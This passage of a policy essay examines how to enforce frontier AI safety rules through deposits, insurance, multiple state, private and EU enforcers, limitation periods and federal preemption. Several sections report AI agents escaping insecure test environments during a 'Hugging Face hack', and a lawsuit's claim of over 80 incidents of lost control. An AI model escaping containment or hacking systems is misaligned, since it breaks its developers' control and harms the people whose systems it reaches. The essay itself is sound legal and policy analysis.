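The proposal also describes three kinds of trigger. The first is a court judgment, which is accurate but slow. The second is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, which is fast but hard to define. The third is total losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about which company was responsible but weakens each company's reason to be careful. One compromise would put the money in escrow as soon as the event was detected and pay it out after a court confirmed liability.

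### Losses larger than any bond

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, roughly one eight-hundredth of that amount. No deposit would come close to covering such a loss either.

This objection rules out relying on deposits to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but deposits could still be used to enforce safety rules. For that purpose, a deposit only has to outweigh what a developer gains by skipping a test, not cover the damage from a pandemic.

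For larger losses, an article in Lawfare proposes making all frontier developers jointly liable for whatever the responsible one cannot pay. Weil also supports punitive damages for near misses, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. A developer could pay those damages because no catastrophe would have bankrupted it.

Critics also doubt that insurers can price a risk with no history. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had records of satellite losses, and sold cyber insurance while they were still gathering data on losses. They need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess. This argument seems reasonable for moderate losses, but Trout's interviews suggest that insurers would not willingly cover much more than $500 million. A deposit avoids the problem because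 nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster to set the deposit's size.

### The burden on smaller developers

A start-up could not post $1.25 billion. If every company instead posted the same share of its revenue, about 4.2%, one with revenue of $500 million would post about $21 million. At a net cost of 6%, it would give up $1.25 million a year.

But a small company might gain much more than $21 million by releasing a dangerous model early, especially if investors judged it by its growth. Its deposit would then be affordable but too small to deter it. The company could use a surety bond instead of cash, although a surety that doubted the company's ability to repay would charge a high fee or ask for collateral.

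### What a legislature could still undo

Congress could repeal the scheme and return every deposit that developers had not yet forfeited. Repeal is harder than a pardon because both chambers have to agree. Money that already belonged to victims would be better protected, since the Constitution generally requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

A scheme can also end because lawmakers fail to renew it. Congress let the tax that finances the oil spill fund lapse from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019. A deposit rule with a three-year limit, like the one on the Great American AI Act's auditing duties, could lapse without a vote to repeal it.

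Another weakness of compulsory insurance is that an insurer pays only if its customer is legally liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers that insurance would probably not work without liability. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, summarizes its model bill for stricter liability, which would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. But the summary lists no duty to insure or post money, so a developer could still owe far more than it could pay.

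OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. If a court accepted that, the developer's insurer might owe the victims nothing, even under a $2 billion policy. But if the developer had posted a deposit to be forfeited for releasing an untested model, it would lose that money whether or not victims could sue.

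## Dividing enforcement among states, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators

A deposit protects a penalty by putting the money out of a lenient official's reach. A legislature can also protect a penalty by letting several bodies impose it, so no single official can waive it. A US president who drops a federal case cannot order California or the European Commission to drop theirs.

### How the chances multiply

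In the running example, a single government with a 50% chance of forgiving the hypothetical developer needs a fine of more than $2.5 billion to deter it. Suppose a second government can impose the same fine for the same conduct and also has a 50% chance of forgiving. If the two decide independently, the chance that both forgive is 25%, and the required fine falls to about $1.67 billion. A third enforcer with the same independent odds cuts the chance that all three forgive to 12.5% and the required fine to about $1.43 billion.

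In practice the decisions are linked. The same recession or lobbying campaign may soften every enforcer at once, and Congress can take away the states' power to sue. Let q be each enforcer's chance of forgiving, n the number of enforcers, and c the chance that some shared cause decides for all of them. The chance that they all forgive is

c × q + (1 − c) × q^n

The table uses q = 50%, and "half linked" means that c is also 50%.

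| Enforcers | All forgive, if independent | Required fine | All forgive, if half linked | Required fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | $2.5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| Two | 25% | $1.67 billion | 37.5% | $2 billion |
| Three | 12.5% | $1.43 billion | 31% | $1.82 billion |

The independence of enforcers matters more than their number. If their decisions are half-linked, even a hundred enforcers would leave a 25% chance that all of them forgive, which is no better than two independent ones.

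The calculation assumes that any one enforcer could collect the whole fine. California could not, because SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million. If every enforcer except California forgave the developer, the developer would pay almost nothing.

Enforcers may also wait for each other to act. If the presence of two others reduced each one's chance of acting from 50% to about 21%, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one of the three would act would still be about 50%, the same as with a single enforcer.

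### State prosecutors after a federal pardon

A president cannot pardon state crimes, and in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) the Supreme Court confirmed that a state and the federal government can each prosecute the same act. Police found a gun in the car of Terance Gamble, who had an earlier robbery conviction, and Alabama convicted him of possessing a gun as a felon. Federal prosecutors then charged him under the equivalent federal law, which added almost three years to his time in prison. Gamble argued that the Constitution forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The Court rejected this by seven votes to two, because an offence is a breach of a particular government's law, and one act can breach the laws of two governments.

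The Constitution lets a state prosecute an executive whom a president has pardoned. But many states, including California, New York and Illinois, have laws that limit prosecutions for conduct a federal court has already dealt with, so the timing of a pardon can decide whether the state can prosecute. A federal jury had already convicted Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, of bank fraud when Manhattan prosecutors charged him in 2019 over some of the same loans. A New York judge dismissed the state case because of the overlap, and Trump later pardoned Manafort. Trump pardoned Steve Bannon, another former aide, before his federal trial over a charity raising money for a border wall. No court had tried Bannon, so Manhattan prosecutors could still charge him. He pleaded guilty in 2025 but avoided prison.

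New York changed its law in 2019 so that the state could prosecute more people after a presidential pardon. The change mainly concerns people close to the president, such as relatives and former staff, and might not cover an AI executive. A state that made reckless AI development a crime could close this gap in the same bill. For now, the state AI laws carry civil penalties, which a federal pardon or trial would not normally block.

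### State attorneys general

States sometimes take up cases that federal officials have dropped. In May 2025 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the bank Capital One over interest on savings accounts, less than three months after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned a similar lawsuit. That August she sued the company behind the payment service Zelle, after the bureau had dropped its own suit against the company in March.

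State attorneys general have also begun to sue AI developers. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection statute and common law. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on October 14 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). They accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Most of the allegations concern children and bad advice, but Arizona's also cover the insecure test environments from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The states want civil penalties and court orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adds specific safeguards.

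The eight states are suing OpenAI separately in the hope of putting their cases before local juries. Separate lawsuits also prevent OpenAI from ending all eight by settling with one lenient official. However, Zweifel-Keegan notes that the lawsuits rely on much the same chat logs and whistleblower accounts, so a flaw in that evidence could weaken all of them.

Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, which suggests that attorneys general do not simply copy a president of their own party. But the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic long demands for documents on the same day, so these cases do not show what Republican attorneys general would do if the White House wanted them to leave OpenAI alone.

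### What California has done with SB 53

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, although a watchdog has twice accused OpenAI of breaking it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit, complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate on its own for long periods. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating, and no outcome appears to be public.

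The Midas Project's accusations in September were easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework to comply with SB 53, promising to place each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which does not cover loss of control, and said it was "confident" that it had complied. Checking whether a company published a risk tier requires little technical judgment, so the September complaint is a good test of whether the attorney general is willing to use the law.

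Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

On November 16 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. Press accounts of the complaint describe claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and do not mention SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also says OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson's *California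 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

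California's Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count many more violations than incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of separate misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. A penalty of $1.25 billion, which would deter the hypothetical developer if nobody forgave it, would require 500,000 violations at $2,500 each. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The Unfair Competition Law could therefore cost a developer far more than the newer SB 53, though the total is much harder to predict.

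### Injured people and whistleblowers

Government officials cannot drop a lawsuit that a private plaintiff has brought. Boeing still faced victims' families in court after federal prosecutors dropped their case against it, and OpenAI was facing private lawsuits well before the states acted. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) lists claims, including wrongful death, over a model that the company allegedly released too early despite internal warnings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that families of seven people killed in a mass shooting in Canada have also sued OpenAI because the gunman had used ChatGPT.

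These plaintiffs can point to a death, but a skipped test usually leaves nobody with an injury to sue over. Advocacy groups are trying to get around this problem. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they sued five leading AI companies on November 12, 2026 to halt further development. Private plaintiffs in federal court generally have to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a fear of future catastrophe may not be enough.

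A legislature can solve this by letting private people sue on the government's behalf. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law, lets a whistleblower sue a company that has defrauded the federal government. The case stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. If the department declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

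The law could apply to a developer that sold a model to a federal agency and lied about having tested it. If the contract was worth $200 million and a court treated the whole price as a loss, the developer would owe $600 million. The law would not cover a developer that skipped a test without making a false claim for government money.

A lenient government can still interfere in whistleblower lawsuits. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* that the Justice Department can join a whistleblower's case late and then ask a judge to dismiss it. Judges have little room to refuse, but the department must make its request in court. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that such lawsuits are unconstitutional because they let people the president never appointed exercise executive power. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*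 may strengthen that argument at the federal level.

States have more freedom to use private enforcers. Since 2004 California has let employees sue for penalties when employers break its labour laws, with most of the money going to the state. SB 53 contains nothing similar. It protects some employees from retaliation if they report dangers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. If those employees could sue when the attorney general declined to, no single official could forgive a developer.

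### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also impose substantial fines, which a US pardon or settlement would not cancel.

The Commission only recently gained the power to fine model providers, and it does not appear to have used it yet. Its best-known action involving a frontier developer's model is an investigation it opened in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The investigation concerns sexualised images that people had made on X with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

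The US government has pressed Europe to relax its digital rules. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. After the Commission fined X €120 million that December, the US State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative also threatened to restrict European companies, including SAP and Spotify.

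This pressure has had mixed results. The Commission delayed the Google fine for a few days after its trade commissioner raised concerns, then imposed it. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months, a delay that European companies had also lobbied for. The proposal left the main duties of general-purpose model providers in place. The Commission is more independent of a US president than any federal agency, but a developer could reasonably hope that a trade deal would soften a fine. A developer could also avoid the Act by keeping a risky model out of Europe, though it would lose sales there.

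### Limitation periods

Any enforcer can forgive a company by letting the limitation period, the deadline for bringing a case, expire. For most federal civil penalties, this period is five years from the violation. A presidential term is four years, so if a one-term administration ignores a violation that occurs during its term, the next administration has at least a year to bring a case, but that may not be enough.

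If the hypothetical developer skips a test on the first day of a lenient government's four-year term, a five-year limitations period leaves the next government one year to sue. If investigating and filing a case takes two years, every violation from the first year of the term goes unpunished, or from the first five years if the lenient government stays for eight. A ten-year limitations period would leave the next government at least two years in either case.

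Congress has lengthened statutes of limitations before. In 2024 it extended the limit for violations of most US economic sanctions from five years to ten. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that a legislature cannot revive a criminal case after the deadline has passed.

Concealment makes the problem worse, because a developer that hid an incident for five years could escape a federal fine. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the five-year period for seeking civil penalties starts when a fraud occurs, not when the government discovers it. An AI law could start the period at discovery, with an outer limit of perhaps ten or fifteen years so that companies don't have to defend themselves after witnesses have forgotten what happened.

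SB 53 appears to set no deadline for suing, so California may have only the one year that state law generally allows for suits over statutory penalties. If a court applied that limit, the time to sue over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex could run out in February 2027. The state's Unfair Competition Law allows four years.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could remove all the state enforcers at once. Suppose the federal government and California each have a 50% chance of forgiving the hypothetical developer. If their decisions are independent, the developer has a 25% chance of escaping both. If a federal government that wants to forgive also has a 60% chance of preempting California's law, that chance rises to 40%, and the required fine rises from $1.67 billion to about $2.1 billion.

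In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

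Colorado's law was the only one the order named. It required developers to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law firm Proskauer described the department's intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado repealed the law before any final ruling, but a federal proposal still targeted it in July, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The state had already postponed the law once under pressure from business, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the repeal.

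States have done better when they kept defending their laws. xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company. On September 4 a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. It also failed to get an injunction against a California law on disclosing training data and has appealed that decision too, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

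None of these cases concerns a law on catastrophic risk, and the equal protection argument against Colorado would be hard to use against SB 53. Congress is the greater threat. The draft Great American AI Act would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. This would almost certainly cover SB 53. Bonta's lawsuit relies on laws that apply to every business, but OpenAI could argue that using them to control how it tests models also targets development. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Bonta sued, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

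Federal officials have attacked state laws but have also taken some steps to police AI companies. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). A president can redirect or close such a task force at any time, but if Congress preempted the states' powers, only Congress could restore them.

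### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a single federal law argue that a model released in one state is available in all of them, so the strictest state sets the rules for people who cannot vote there. A developer also has to track separate duties. New York, for example, gives it 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. These duties overlap more than they conflict, because a report sent within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline. The extra paperwork is a modest cost for a company with $500 million in revenue.

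Some pressures on developers do conflict. In September 2026, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Less than two months later, the advocacy groups sued to make AI companies stop. Congress could resolve this conflict by stating which kinds of cooperation on safety are lawful, but a state could not, because the main antitrust laws are federal.

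Over-punishment is a more serious objection. If three enforcers could each fine the invented developer $2.5 billion, it might owe $7.5 billion for a violation that earned it $500 million. Innocent developers would face more risk too. If each of the 50 state attorneys general independently had a 2% chance of bringing an unfounded case, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. Many attorneys general run for higher office, and suing a famous company attracts attention. A developer can avoid a fine for skipping a test by running it, but it cannot be sure of avoiding liability under terms as broad as "unfair" or "nuisance".

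Congress could prevent excessive total penalties by making each enforcer deduct what the developer has already paid for the same violation. Another enforcer's decision to close its case should not reduce the penalty further. If the fine was $1.67 billion and a lenient federal government settled for $100 million, a state could still collect $1.57 billion.

A national standard can also have more than one enforcer. Since 2009 state attorneys general have been able to sue under the federal health privacy law, so hospitals have one set of federal rules and many potential enforcers. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets some state attorneys general sue, but it loses much of the benefit by stopping their cases whenever the federal government files its own. Congress could keep the national standard and let a state's case resume if the federal one ended in a settlement far below the usual penalty.
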